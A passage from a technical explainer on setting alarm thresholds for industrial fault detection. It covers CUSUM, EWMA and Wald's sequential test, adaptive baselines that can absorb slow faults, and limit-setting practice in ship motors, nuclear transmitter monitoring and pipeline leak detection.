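Adnan also analyses a looser timer that raises the alarm when $n_1$ of the last $n$ samples exceed the threshold, so that one low reading during a fault doesn't restart the count. He designs the timer by weighing the false-alarm rate, the missed-fault rate and the detection delay together. If the delay is ignored, a longer timer will look better.

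A deadband, the other usual fix for chattering, has one level that raises the alarm and a lower one that clears it. Tulsyan (2019) describes it as far more common in industry than the delay timer. In the running example, with a threshold of 3.08 and no deadband, the alarm sounds about eight times during a fifteen-minute fault. If the alarm clears only below 1.5, it sounds two or three times. Naghoosi (2011), in *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering*, derives formulas that link repeated alarms to the distribution of the data and to the threshold, deadband and timer, so that an engineer can choose these three settings together.

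In this example, a deadband keeps the alarm on for about 85% of the faulty samples instead of 47%, which raises a detection rate computed sample by sample. But the operator learns of the fault no earlier than with the threshold alone, and the deadband catches no fault that the threshold would miss.

### Charts that remember

A delay timer discards information, since a score of 6 counts the same as a score just over the threshold. Two control charts from the 1950s keep the size of each score. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which Roberts introduced in 1959, blends each new score $s_t$ with the previous average:

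$$W_t = \lambda s_t + (1-\lambda) W_{t-1}, \qquad \text{alarm when } W_t > L\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}$$

The normal scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $W_0 = 0$. The square root is the standard deviation that $W_t$ settles to, and $L$ is the number of these standard deviations at which the limit is set. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the chart is an ordinary threshold, and near 0 it uses many past scores.

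The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which Page published in 1954, adds up the amounts by which scores exceed a reference value $k$ and never goes below zero:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + s_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm when } C_t > h$$

Normal scores are usually below $k$, so the sum keeps falling back to zero, but during a fault it climbs. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the best $k$ as half the shift the engineer wants to detect. Among charts with the same time between false alarms, this choice detects that shift with the shortest delay.

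Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* applies an EWMA chart ($\lambda = 0.25$, $L = 3$) and a CUSUM chart ($k = 0.5$, $h = 5$) to the same 16 readings. No reading exceeds 2.6, so a limit of three standard deviations would never have raised an alarm. The last four readings, 2.6, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.0, bring the EWMA to 1.17, just over its limit of 1.13, and the CUSUM to 5.1, just over its limit of 5, so both charts raise an alarm at the sixteenth reading.

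If the scores are independent, the upper limit of each chart gives about three false alarms a day with these settings on the 30-second schedule. The table compares the charts with the simpler rules at the same false-alarm rate.

| Rule | Average delay, shift of 3 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample above 3.08 | 1.1 minutes | 27 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Two in a row above 1.84 | 1.2 minutes | 15 minutes | 67 minutes |
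| Three in a row above 1.25 | 1.6 minutes | 12 minutes | 55 minutes |
| EWMA | 1.2 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 24 minutes |
| CUSUM | 1.3 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 19 minutes |

The plain threshold has the shortest average delay for the large shift, but only by seconds. The charts detect the milder faults about five times faster than the plain threshold does.

The difference grows when fewer false alarms are allowed. At one false alarm a week, the CUSUM needs an $h$ of about 8 and takes 8 minutes to detect a shift of 1. The single-sample threshold rises to 3.9 and takes more than four hours to detect the same shift. A site with 50 detectors, which can tolerate about one false alarm a week from each, has the most to gain from accumulating evidence.

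### Wald's test

An engineer using the charts sets a limit on false alarms and then has to work out how many faults will be missed. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the engineer set limits on both. Wald developed it in 1943 for inspecting munitions with as few test firings as possible, and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

The test compares two descriptions of the scores, one for normal operation and one for a stated fault. Each sample adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running sum. If normal scores follow N(0,1) and the fault shifts the mean by $\delta$, the sum after $n$ samples is

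$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p(s_t \mid \text{fault})}{p(s_t \mid \text{normal})} = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\delta s_t - \frac{\delta^2}{2}\right)$$

If $\Lambda_n$ reaches an upper bound $a$, the test ends with an alarm. If it drops to a lower bound $b$, the test ends with a verdict of normal. Between the bounds, the test takes another sample.

Let $\alpha$ be the chance of an alarm in normal operation and $\beta$ the chance of a normal verdict during the fault. To find $a$, consider every sequence of scores that ends in an alarm. At that point the sum is at least $a$, so each such sequence is at least $e^a$ times as probable during the fault as in normal operation. Adding up all these sequences gives $1-\beta$ for the fault and $\alpha$ for normal operation, so

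$$1 - \beta \ge e^{a}\alpha$$

The sequences that end in a normal verdict are at most $e^b$ times as probable during the fault, which gives $\beta \le e^{b}(1-\alpha)$. Wald treated both relations as equalities and solved for the bounds:

$$a = \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad b = \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

The approximation ignores the small amount by which the last sample carries the sum past a bound. According to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, this usually makes the true errors smaller than the stated ones. It also makes the test slightly longer.

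Take $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta = 0.01$ and a shift of one standard deviation. The upper bound is $\ln 990 = 6.90$ and the lower bound is $-4.60$. During the fault, the sum rises by $\delta^2/2 = 0.5$ per sample on average. Wald proved that the expected final sum equals the expected number of samples times the average step, so

$$E[n \mid \text{fault}] \approx \frac{(1-\beta)\,a + \beta\, b}{\delta^2/2} = \frac{0.99 \times 6.90 - 0.01 \times 4.60}{0.5} \approx 13.6$$

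Detection therefore takes about 14 samples, or 7 minutes. The same calculation for normal operation gives 9.2 samples. Each tenfold cut in $\alpha$ raises the upper bound by 2.3 and so lengthens the wait by about five samples.

A test with a fixed number of samples and the same error limits would need 30 samples, or 15 minutes. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer samples on average than the sequential test, whether or not there is a fault. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) shows that when the two error limits are equal, the sequential test cuts the average number of samples by between 36% and 75%, and the saving grows as the limits get stricter. When the limits are very unequal, the saving can shrink to almost nothing for whichever of the two states takes longer to confirm. In the example here, the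 saving is 54% during the fault.

Humenik and Gross (1989), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Tests for Reactor Signal Validation and Sensor Surveillance Applications*, tried the test on 700 readings from a pair of detectors at a research reactor in Idaho, using the difference between the two signals as the score. With both error limits at 0.001 and a shift of about one standard deviation, the test should in theory have needed 14 samples per decision, and it needed 15 on the recordings. A test with a fixed sample size would have needed 39. The test was therefore about as fast on real data as predicted, but 700 readings yield fewer than 50 decisions at 15 samples each, too few to check an error rate of one in a thousand.

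### One test is not one day

The $\alpha$ in these formulas is the chance of a false alarm in one test, and a plant runs the test repeatedly. Gross and Hoyer (1992), in *Spectrum-Transformed Sequential Testing Method for Signal Validation Applications*, reset the sum to zero after each normal verdict and continued testing. At 9.2 samples per test, there are about 313 tests a day in the example, so an $\alpha$ of 0.001 gives a false alarm about every three days. For one false alarm a week, $\alpha$ has to be about 0.0005.

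Repeating the test is less of a problem for the missed-fault limit. If a test wrongly ends with a normal verdict while the fault continues, the next one starts at once, so the error usually just delays the alarm. The figure of 14 samples applies when the fault and the test start together. If the sum has already drifted down to −3 when the fault begins, the alarm takes about 18 samples on average.

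The CUSUM avoids that extra wait. For a shift of 1 and $k = 0.5$, its steps are the same as those of Wald's test, and resetting at zero is like starting a new test as soon as the evidence favours normal operation. That is also why the best $k$ is half the shift, where a score is equally likely with or without the shift.

### When the assumptions fail

The stated error limits hold only if the scores follow the assumed normal distribution, the samples are independent, and the fault has the stated size.

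When scores have heavy tails, one reading can decide a test. A single score of 10, perhaps from an electrical spike, adds 9.5 to the sum and takes it past 6.90. A NASA technical brief reports unacceptably high rates of both false and missed alarms when the residuals don't follow a bell curve. Milder departures from a bell curve may do little harm. The reactor signals failed formal tests of normality, but Humenik and Gross found that the average test length was seldom more than 10% above the prediction.

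Gross and Hoyer consider correlation the more serious problem. They designed a test with a 1% false-alarm probability, but on raw signals from two reactor detectors during normal operation, the measured false-alarm frequency was 7.3%. It fell to 0.9% when they first subtracted the eight strongest periodic components from each signal. However, they recorded the signals at steady full power, and operators of a plant that changes load would have to find those components again for each operating regime.

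An engineer can reduce the dependence on both assumptions by treating the CUSUM's running value as a new anomaly score. The engineer takes the highest value in each long block of normal operation and sets the limit $h$ from these values, using the same ranking rules as for any other score. The blocks have to be long enough that each one has little effect on the sum in the next.

Assuming the wrong fault size can delay the decision. If the test expects a shift of 1 and the fault causes 3, the alarm comes after about three samples. If the fault causes only 0.5, the sum doesn't tend to rise or fall, so a test takes about 32 samples and ends in an alarm only 40% of the time. On the reactor data, the tests also took longest when the shift was half the stated size, averaging 43 samples and splitting evenly between the two verdicts. Because a pure sequential test has no maximum length, TU Berlin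 recommends forcing a decision at a deadline, which does little harm if the deadline is at least twice the expected test length.

The accumulating methods are also more sensitive to small changes in normal operation. If the normal scores drift up by a quarter of a standard deviation, false alarms rise from three a day to about seven with the single-sample threshold of 3.08, and from three a day to about 21 with the CUSUM. The CUSUM rises more because it adds up a harmless offset in the same way as a fault.

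## Can a threshold follow the plant without learning to ignore faults?

A fixed threshold becomes unreliable when normal operation shifts, and an accumulating chart becomes unreliable sooner. An engineer can let the detector adapt by updating the baseline from which it measures each score, the threshold, or the model that produces the scores. All three updates use recent data, which may contain a fault.

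### A baseline that moves

The simplest adjustment subtracts a moving average from each score. Let $s$ be the score and $B$ the baseline. If the baseline follows the score with a time constant $T$, then

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = \frac{s - B}{T}$$

The detector raises an alarm when the gap $s - B$ between the score and the baseline exceeds the threshold $h$. If cooling water warms over a summer and the scores slowly rise, the baseline rises with them and the gap stays near zero.

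Now suppose a fault starts at time zero and raises the score by $r$ units an hour, so that $s = rt$. The gap $g = s - B$ grows by $r$ from the fault and shrinks by $g/T$ as the baseline catches up:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = r - \frac{g}{T}, \qquad g(t) = rT\left(1 - e^{-t/T}\right)$$

The gap between the score and the baseline widens until both climb at the same rate, then stays at $rT$. If $rT$ is no larger than $h$, the alarm never sounds, however large the fault becomes. With a threshold of 3 units and a time constant of 12 hours, the alarm misses any fault that grows by 0.25 units an hour or less.

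| Growth per hour | Alarm with a fixed baseline | Alarm with a moving baseline | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3 hours | 3.5 hours | 12 units |
| 0.5 units | 6 hours | 8.3 hours | 6 units |
| 0.3 units | 10 hours | 21.5 hours | 3.6 units |
| 0.25 units | 12 hours | never | 3 units |
| 0.1 units | 30 hours | never | 1.2 units |

A plain average of the last 24 hours behaves much the same, because it lags a steady rise by half its length.

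Because scores scatter randomly, some samples exceed the threshold even when the gap is smaller than the threshold. In the running example, normal scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 3 gives about four false alarms a day. For a fault growing by 0.2 units an hour, the gap settles at 2.4 and 27% of samples exceed the threshold, so the operators would notice it. At 0.01 units an hour, the gap is 0.12 and alarms rise only from four a day to six. After a month the score would have risen by seven units without giving the operators a reason to investigate.

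If a sudden fault raises the score by 6 units and keeps it there, the alarm sounds at once but clears after about eight hours, because by then the baseline has risen by 3 units.

### How a fault becomes part of normal

A threshold recalculated from recent scores can fail in the same way. Suppose an engineer sets it each day at the 99.9th percentile of the previous day's scores. On clean data from the running example, this gives a threshold of 3.09, which catches 46% of faulty samples. If the previous day contained one undetected fifteen-minute fault, about 1% of the scores come from the fault. The 99.9th percentile then lies among the fault scores, at about 4.3, and the detector catches only 10% of faulty samples the next day. Operators could mistake this for an improvement because false alarms drop from about three a day to one every five or six weeks.

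Contamination, meaning faults in the data used to set the threshold, does the most harm when the permitted false-alarm rate is low. Once the share of faulty samples exceeds that rate, the faults largely determine the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) describes the same effect for conformal p-values, which become too large when the calibration set contains faults, so the detector misses more new faults. If the faults score lower than normal samples, as stuck sensors can, the p-values may instead be too small, pushing false alarms above their limit.

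A common safeguard is to leave any sample that raised an alarm out of the threshold update. DSPOT, the version of the tail-fitting method SPOT for drifting data, subtracts the average of the last $d$ unflagged values from each new value, then fits the tail to the differences. Flagged samples change neither the average nor the tail.

That guard still lets fault data into the average, because 54% of the faulty samples in the running example raise no alarm at a threshold of 3.09. If $d$ is 20, the average consists entirely of fault data in under 20 minutes, and the fault then looks normal. The guard can also block an update that the average needs. If a technician replaces a flow meter and the readings jump permanently by a large amount, every new sample raises an alarm, so the average never updates and the alarm continues until somebody resets it.

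An engineer can reduce the leak by leaving out the whole period around an alarm, but that makes the lock-up more likely. No setting removes both problems, because in the first hours a harmless jump and a fault can produce identical scores. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes this ambiguity as inherent whenever drift and anomalies occur together.

### Conformal thresholds that adjust themselves

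Conformal methods can adapt in two ways. One changes the level at which the p-value raises an alarm. In a rule that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, the level $\alpha_t$ moves after every decision:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - a_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target rate, $\gamma$ is a small step size, and $a_t$ is 1 if the last decision raised an alarm and 0 if not. With a target of 0.1%, one alarm lowers the level by as much as 999 quiet decisions raise it, so over a long run the share of decisions that raise an alarm settles at 0.1% regardless of the scores. This happens even during a fault, so if a bearing runs damaged for a month, the rule brings the alarm rate back to 0.1%.

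The other way gives each past score $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, so that the scores most like current operation count most. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, a paper by IBM researchers from April 2026, uses this approach. Its guarantee does not need exchangeability, but it has an extra term:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha + \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

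$d_i$ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if the new score swapped places with past score $i$. If the scores are exchangeable, every $d_i$ is zero and the usual limit applies. If the plant has changed, the extra term can be large, and an engineer with one plant's records can't calculate it. The formula therefore helps show which scores to give more weight to, but it doesn't give operators a limit they can rely on.

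The IBM method therefore learns the weights, adjusting them after every ten samples so that recent p-values spread more evenly between 0 and 1, as they would in normal operation. The researchers applied it to the errors of three pre-trained forecasting models, without further training, on seven public collections of single-sensor recordings. Most of the collections come from web services and similar sources, and none comes from a process plant.

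With the forecaster Chronos, the false-alarm rate was 7.7%, against 11.1% for a fixed conformal calibration and 12.3% for a bell curve fitted to the errors. These rates are for the threshold with the best F1, chosen in hindsight. The area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.310 with the fixed calibration to 0.355. The calibration error, which measures the gap between the actual and nominal false-alarm rates, fell from 0.038 to 0.025.

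Reweighting made the nominal rate more trustworthy, but 7.7% is still 222 false alarms a day on the 30-second schedule, and the variation between collections was larger than the gain. The researchers also observed that the method flags the start of an anomalous stretch and then "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution". They count this as an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms. That may be true for a brief disturbance in web traffic, but in a plant, an alarm for a leak would clear while the leak continued.

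### Correcting for load, and a study of ship motors

A detector that reads a motor's power doesn't have to infer from its scores that the motor is working harder. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2025) applies this idea to the electric motors that drive ships. Its model predicts winding temperature from power, speed, torque, cooling-air temperature and the time since the motor last started or stopped. The detector uses a CUSUM to accumulate evidence from the residuals, so a hot winding at full power raises no alarm if the model predicted that temperature.

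The correction can hide a fault that changes one of the model's inputs. For example, a failing cooler warms the cooling air, so the model predicts higher winding temperatures, and part of the fault's effect disappears from the residual.

Known inputs also can't account for a change that no sensor records. On several ships, a maintenance job changed how the motors were cooled, and on one motor the residuals dropped to about −7 °C and stayed there. Tveten and Stakkeland call this blinding, because a fault then has to heat the windings by about 7 °C more before the detector responds.

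They compared two ways of correcting the offset. One subtracts a moving average of the residuals with a half-life of eight hours. The other waits until a CUSUM test finds a shift that has lasted at least a day, then subtracts the average of about seven hours of residuals. Both ignore the most recent four hours, because the one real overheating fault they had analysed took about two hours to reach failure.

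Their data covered 45 motors on 15 ships, 162 motor-years in all. They set the alarm threshold to allow five false alarms on the validation data, or about one per motor every 11 years. Then they added 1,000 simulated faults to the test data in each of three scenarios: the real downward drifts, the same drifts reversed, and no drift. Each fault heated one spot by 0.62 °C a minute until it reached 145 °C, the temperature at which they assumed the motor fails.

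| Drift in normal temperature | Method | False alarms | Faults missed, of 1,000 | Median warning before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | No adjustment | 189 | 58 | 49 minutes |
| Upward | Moving average | 4 | 95 | 42 minutes |
| Upward | Fixed limit, 130 °C | 1 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| None | No adjustment | 13 | 66 | 49 minutes |
| None | Moving average | 4 | 57 | 49 minutes |
| None | Fixed limit, 130 °C | 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
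| Downward | No adjustment | 4 | 68 | 48 minutes |
| Downward | Moving average | 4 | 30 | 56 minutes |
| Downward | Fixed limit, 130 °C | 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |

After an upward drift, the moving average cut false alarms from 189 to 4 but missed 37 more faults. After a downward drift, it missed fewer than half as many faults as the detector without adjustment. That detector gave only four false alarms in this case, so nobody could have told from its alarm count that it was missing more faults. The CUSUM correction missed nearly the same number of faults as the moving average but gave nine or ten false alarms.

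The fixed limit missed no faults, partly because every fault was simulated to push the temperature past 130 °C. Tveten and Stakkeland add that nobody could have set the limit that low without detailed knowledge of the motors' history. They suggest using the learned detector for early warning and the fixed limit as a backup.

The lag formula shows why that pairing is a good one. An eight-hour half-life is a time constant of 11.5 hours, and the four ignored hours add to the lag, so a steady rise of $r$ leaves a residual of about $15.5r$. The detector begins to accumulate evidence only when the residual exceeds 15 °C, so it would never respond to a fault that heats the windings by less than about 1 °C an hour. Every simulated fault was almost 40 times faster than that. The fixed limit covers these slower faults. At 0.9 °C an hour, it sounds more than 16 hours before the motor reaches 145 °C.

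### A separate threshold for each situation

When a plant moves between known operating regimes, an engineer can keep a threshold for each and switch between them. In September 2026, Ha, Beuster and colleagues tested this on factory network traffic in *Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic*. The machines exchanged data using the industrial protocol OPC UA over a private 5G network. Because the traffic is encrypted, a detector sees only features such as the size, timing and direction of packets. These features change when a device loses its connection and reconnects, so the detector may mistake the reconnection for an attack.

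Ha and colleagues used four classifiers already trained on labelled attacks, without changing them. Each scores five seconds of traffic at a time. They recorded 522 captures of about ten minutes each on a testbed that emulates a warehouse. Some captures contained harmless reconnections, some contained attacks and some contained both. The network's control messages show when a device reconnects. During that activity and for 35 seconds afterwards, the detector used a higher threshold.

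They chose the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those that lowered detection on validation captures by no more than a set number of percentage points. They fixed five such limits in advance, from 0 to 5 points. The table gives false-alarm rates on separate test captures, with the loss of detection in brackets.

| Classifier | Stable network | Reconnections, old threshold | Allowance of 1 point | Allowance of 5 points |
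|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.99% | 7.27% | 6.78% (0.9 points) | 4.95% (5.4 points) |
| Random forest | 4.60% | 5.14% | 4.86% (0.8 points) | 3.78% (5.7 points) |
| Support vector machine | 4.86% | 7.59% | 6.18% (1.8 points) | 4.72% (6.3 points) |
| XGBoost | 4.95% | 6.73% | 5.91% (1.4 points) | 4.47% (5.9 points) |

With the largest allowance, false alarms fell by 27% to 38% overall and by 73% to 81% during the reconnection periods. The detection rate had been between 72% and 81%, so a loss of about six points is considerable, and all of it occurs in the periods when the higher threshold applies. With an allowance of zero, three of the four classifiers kept their old thresholds, so false alarms could hardly be reduced without lowering the detection rate.

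The test also shows that a limit met in validation may not hold afterwards. When the allowed loss was one point, the support vector machine lost 1.8 points on the test captures. When it was five points, all four classifiers lost more than that.

Even the best false alarm rate, 3.78%, means about 650 false alarms a day at one decision every five seconds. Most of those occur outside the reconnection periods, when the old threshold still applies. Ha and colleagues don't compare their method with a single higher threshold used all the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from switching thresholds and how much from using a higher one.

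Switching thresholds also lets an attacker who can force a device to reconnect turn on the lenient threshold at will. Ha and colleagues exclude that case, and in their captures the attack and the reconnection always affected different devices. Likewise, in a process plant, the signal that selects the threshold should be one that a fault can't easily imitate, such as the operator's command to start up. If the detector infers start-up from unsteady flows, a failing pump could trigger the start-up threshold.

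### Refitting the model

Correcting an offset doesn't help if sensors begin to vary together in a new way, because the model itself then has to change. DAICS, a system built by Abdelaty and colleagues, updates its neural network's weights from a small number of new samples and automatically retunes the threshold from recent prediction errors. *TARD* (2025) goes further and adapts a detector continuously while it runs, without labels, so that a model built on one machine can work on others in the fleet.

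In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) adjusted the threshold more slowly. They retrained their detectors on each month of telemetry from two European Space Agency missions, after removing outliers, and used the new models on the next month's data. Each month they also calculated a new threshold by fitting a distribution to the tail of the scores, as SPOT does, for a nominal rate of 1%. They moved the threshold in use only a twentieth of the way towards the new one, and never by more than 5%. If the correct threshold doubled overnight, theirs would need about 14 months to make up half the difference.

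The detector found 41% of the anomalous events on the first mission, with event precision of 0.85, and 62% on the second, with event precision of 0.72. It flagged 2.3% of normal samples on the first mission and 19.9% on the second. The nominal rate was 1%, which Alcarria and colleagues describe as a target, not a guarantee. They report no run without the limit on threshold changes, so its contribution is unknown.

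A limit on the threshold doesn't protect the model either. If a fault lasts all month, a network trained on that month learns to reproduce the fault and gives it lower anomaly scores. Removing outliers helps little, because a fault that fills the month doesn't stand out from the rest of the data.

A model that updates itself also removes evidence that something has changed. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, studied a classifier that keeps learning while a separate CUSUM-type test monitors its errors for drift. In their experiments, the classifier's routine small updates removed 98.6% of the extra error after a change, often before the test had enough evidence to respond. They studied general data streams rather than plant data, but the same problem would arise wherever a monitor tracks the errors of a model that is correcting them. An engineer can avoid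 it by running a frozen copy of the original model alongside and monitoring the copy's errors.

### Limits on the adjustment itself

Smoke detectors face a similar problem. Dust builds up in the sensing chamber and raises the signal in clean air, so many detectors slowly raise their alarm threshold to compensate. A slow fire also raises the signal, so the compensation could hide it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Fire Detection and Alarm Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international standard ISO 7240-7, limits how much harm the compensation may do.

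The standard assumes that any seriously dangerous fire raises the signal by at least a quarter of the alarm threshold every hour. For fires that grow faster than that, a compensated detector may take at most 1.6 times as long to sound as an uncompensated one, plus a 100-second tolerance. At the slowest rate covered, an alarm that would have come after 4 hours must come within 6.4 hours. The total compensation must stay below 60% of the original threshold.

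The same rule can be applied directly to an industrial detector. By the lag formula, a moving baseline meets the 1.6 limit at that rate if its time constant is at least about 6.2 hours. Total compensation needs a separate cap, because the formula doesn't limit how far the baseline can climb.

Massingberd-Mundy and Vayeda, of the detector maker Xtralis, criticise the equivalent European rules. The rules don't cover a fire that grows so slowly that an uncompensated detector would take five hours to detect it, and the two write that such a fire could go undetected indefinitely. They also point out that the rules don't require a detector to undo its compensation, so a day of smoke from a forest fire could leave it insensitive after the air clears. Xtralis sells detectors without drift compensation, so it has an interest in the argument. But both points also apply to industrial anomaly detection,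 where, for example, a baseline that rises with a dirty feed has to come down again when the feed is clean.

For a plant, these lessons lead to a few practical guards:

- **Ignore the latest data.** Leave out a stretch longer than the faults the detector is meant to catch. In the motor study this was four hours, twice the length of the known fault.
- **Freeze around alarms.** Stop updating from some time before the alarm until a person has found the cause. This prevents a flagged fault from entering the baseline, but it does nothing for a fault that never raised an alarm.
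- **Cap the total.** Measure the adjustment from the original setting. A limit of 5% a month still allows a threshold to double in 15 months.
- **Keep a limit that never adapts.** Place it on the physical quantity, as with the 130 °C limit on the motors, so that it catches whatever the adaptive detector has absorbed.

### When to adapt, and when to ask someone

Whether a moving baseline can work depends on how fast the fault grows and how fast the plant drifts harmlessly. With an alarm threshold $h$, it can catch a fault that grows at rate $r$ only if its time constant $T$ is longer than $h/r$. At twice that length, the alarm comes about 39% later than with a fixed baseline. The baseline also lags a harmless drift of speed $q$ by $qT$, so $T$ must be short enough to keep this offset small.

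Suppose warming cooling water raises normal scores by 2 units over 90 days, and a fault raises them by 3 units in two days. With a threshold of 3 and a time constant of four days, the offset is only 0.09 units and the alarm catches the fault after 2.8 days. If the fault takes three weeks to grow by 3 units, the same calculation gives a time constant of 42 days. By the end of the 90 days the offset is then about 0.8 units, and false alarms rise from four a day to more than 40. No time constant both follows the warming closely and catches the slow fault reliably, so the engineer should put the water temperature into the model instead.

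Adaptation is justified when the faults that matter develop much faster than the harmless changes, a fixed limit covers the slow faults, and a shift has been demonstrated. Shi and colleagues' updates helped some detectors that had drifted badly but ruined GeCo, which had not drifted. A small correction for a measured cause, such as load or weather, can run automatically if its size is capped.

When the scores can't show whether a change is harmless, a person should decide whether to accept it. The change is usually a permanent jump, and somebody at the plant often knows the reason. The drifts on the ships all came from maintenance work, so an entry in the maintenance log could have prompted an engineer to reset the baseline the same day, while the algorithm needed at least a day of shifted data. An unexplained jump calls for an inspection before anyone accepts it as normal.

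Refitting a whole model changes every score at once, and it should also wait for approval. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of computer models that run alongside real equipment, describes keeping an idle model alongside the live one. Detected drift triggers further validation, and engineers can compare the two models before they switch. They can run both on recorded faults to see whether the new model still catches them. For smoke detectors, ISO 7240-7 allows changes to the manufacturer's settings only with a code, a tool or other special means, or by breaking a seal.

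An adaptive detector also needs a different kind of monitoring. At SWaT, a tenfold rise in alarms revealed that the plant had drifted, but a threshold that adjusts itself would keep the alarm count steady. The drift would show up in the adjustments instead, so engineers should plot how far the baseline and threshold have moved from their approved values, and agree on a distance at which someone must inspect the equipment.

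## How do nuclear plants, pipelines, water utilities and railways set and check their limits?

When a detector is allowed to adapt, engineers have to agree on how far it may drift before someone inspects the equipment. Nuclear plants apply a similar rule to the transmitters that feed their safety systems. Pipelines, water utilities and railways also rely on alarm limits, and official reports on all four sectors record who chose the limits, how many alarms were false and how faults were missed. Most of the detectors are simpler than a neural network, but their owners also had to balance false alarms against missed faults.

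### Pressure transmitters in nuclear plants

A reactor usually has several transmitters measuring the same pressure, level or flow. Technicians traditionally calibrate them by hand during refuelling outages, and about 90% need no adjustment. Online monitoring is meant to avoid these unnecessary calibrations. A computer averages the readings of a group and flags any transmitter that deviates from the average by more than a set limit. Technicians then check the flagged transmitters at the next outage.

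The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved this approach in 2000 with fourteen conditions. Shumaker writes in *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies* that the industry found a few of them too restrictive and costly and did not use the approval. His company, Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), submitted a new method in 2020, and the NRC accepted it in a safety evaluation dated 11 August 2021.

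The *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* describes how a nuclear plant sets the monitoring limit for its safety transmitters. Each transmitter already has an "as-found" tolerance, the most it may have drifted by its next calibration and still count as working properly. Engineers derive this tolerance from the calculations that make sure an automatic shutdown comes before the reactor reaches a safety limit. NRC staff expect the monitoring limit to be tighter than the tolerance, but not so tight that it needlessly flags sound transmitters. A plant can use AMS's method to calculate the limit or justify its own, and it must apply to the NRC for a licence amendment before it can drop the fixed calibration schedule.

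The limit is therefore based on the size of drift that matters for safety, and the false-alarm rate follows from that limit. In the sequential tests that Humenik and Gross tried on reactor signals, the chances of a false alarm and a missed alarm were instead stated in advance. For the AMS method, NRC staff relied on records of how often monitoring and hand calibration had agreed.

The clearest records come from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant that ran monitoring and hand calibration at the same time. The results matched in 81.8% of cases. In 17.7%, monitoring flagged a transmitter that technicians found had not drifted significantly. In the remaining 0.5%, technicians found a bad transmitter that monitoring had missed.

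The 0.5% is a share of all calibrations, so the missed-fault rate is higher. If one transmitter in ten at Sizewell B needed adjusting, as in the American records, monitoring missed 5% of the drifted transmitters and flagged about 20% of the sound ones, and about 35% of its flags were correct.

A false-alarm rate of 20% would be intolerable in a control room, but here a false alarm only leads to a calibration that technicians would have done anyway under the old schedule. On the same assumption, they would calibrate about 27 of every 100 transmitters instead of all of them.

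The regulator was more concerned about the misses. The NRC questioned AMS about the few cases in *Online Monitoring Technology to Extend Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2021) in which a transmitter had drifted in the unsafe direction without being flagged. NRC staff accepted that the disagreements had plausible explanations, usually errors in the hand calibration. AMS also argued that calibrating every transmitter by hand would have produced an error rate above 0.5%.

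Comparing transmitters with their own average misses drift that they share. If all four transmitters in a group drift upwards together, the average rises with them, much as a moving baseline absorbs a slow fault. The NRC asked for evidence on this, and AMS found no sign of such common drift at Sizewell B over many fuel cycles. The approved method still includes a "backstop", a maximum interval within which technicians must calibrate at least one transmitter in every group by hand. The interval is shorter for groups at greater risk of drifting together. NRC staff noted in their questions to AMS that the backstop also ties each group to an outside measurement standard, the subject of the first of the fourteen conditions from 2000.

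Two other rules cover conditions for which monitoring has little data. Plants must collect data during start-up and shutdown as well as steady running. The pressure may never come near the level that triggers a shutdown, so engineers must show that a transmitter accurate in its usual range would also be accurate at that level. If they can't, the transmitter stays on the fixed calibration schedule.

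The method detects 31 of the 35 known ways these transmitters fail. The other four mainly slow a transmitter's response without shifting its reading, so AMS adds a separate analysis of how quickly each transmitter follows small fluctuations. AMS says six reactor units have approved licence amendments, and it has submitted applications for 11 more.

### Leak alarms on oil pipelines

Pipeline companies detect leaks by comparing the oil entering a line with the oil leaving it. Software predicts the flow and pressure along the line, compares the predictions with meter readings, and sounds an alarm if the missing volume passes a threshold. In 2010 the Canadian company Enbridge calculated this imbalance over windows of five minutes, 20 minutes and two hours. A large leak shows up within five minutes, while a small one takes longer to stand out from measurement error. A lower threshold would catch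 smaller leaks, but it would also trigger more alarms when pumps start or valves close.

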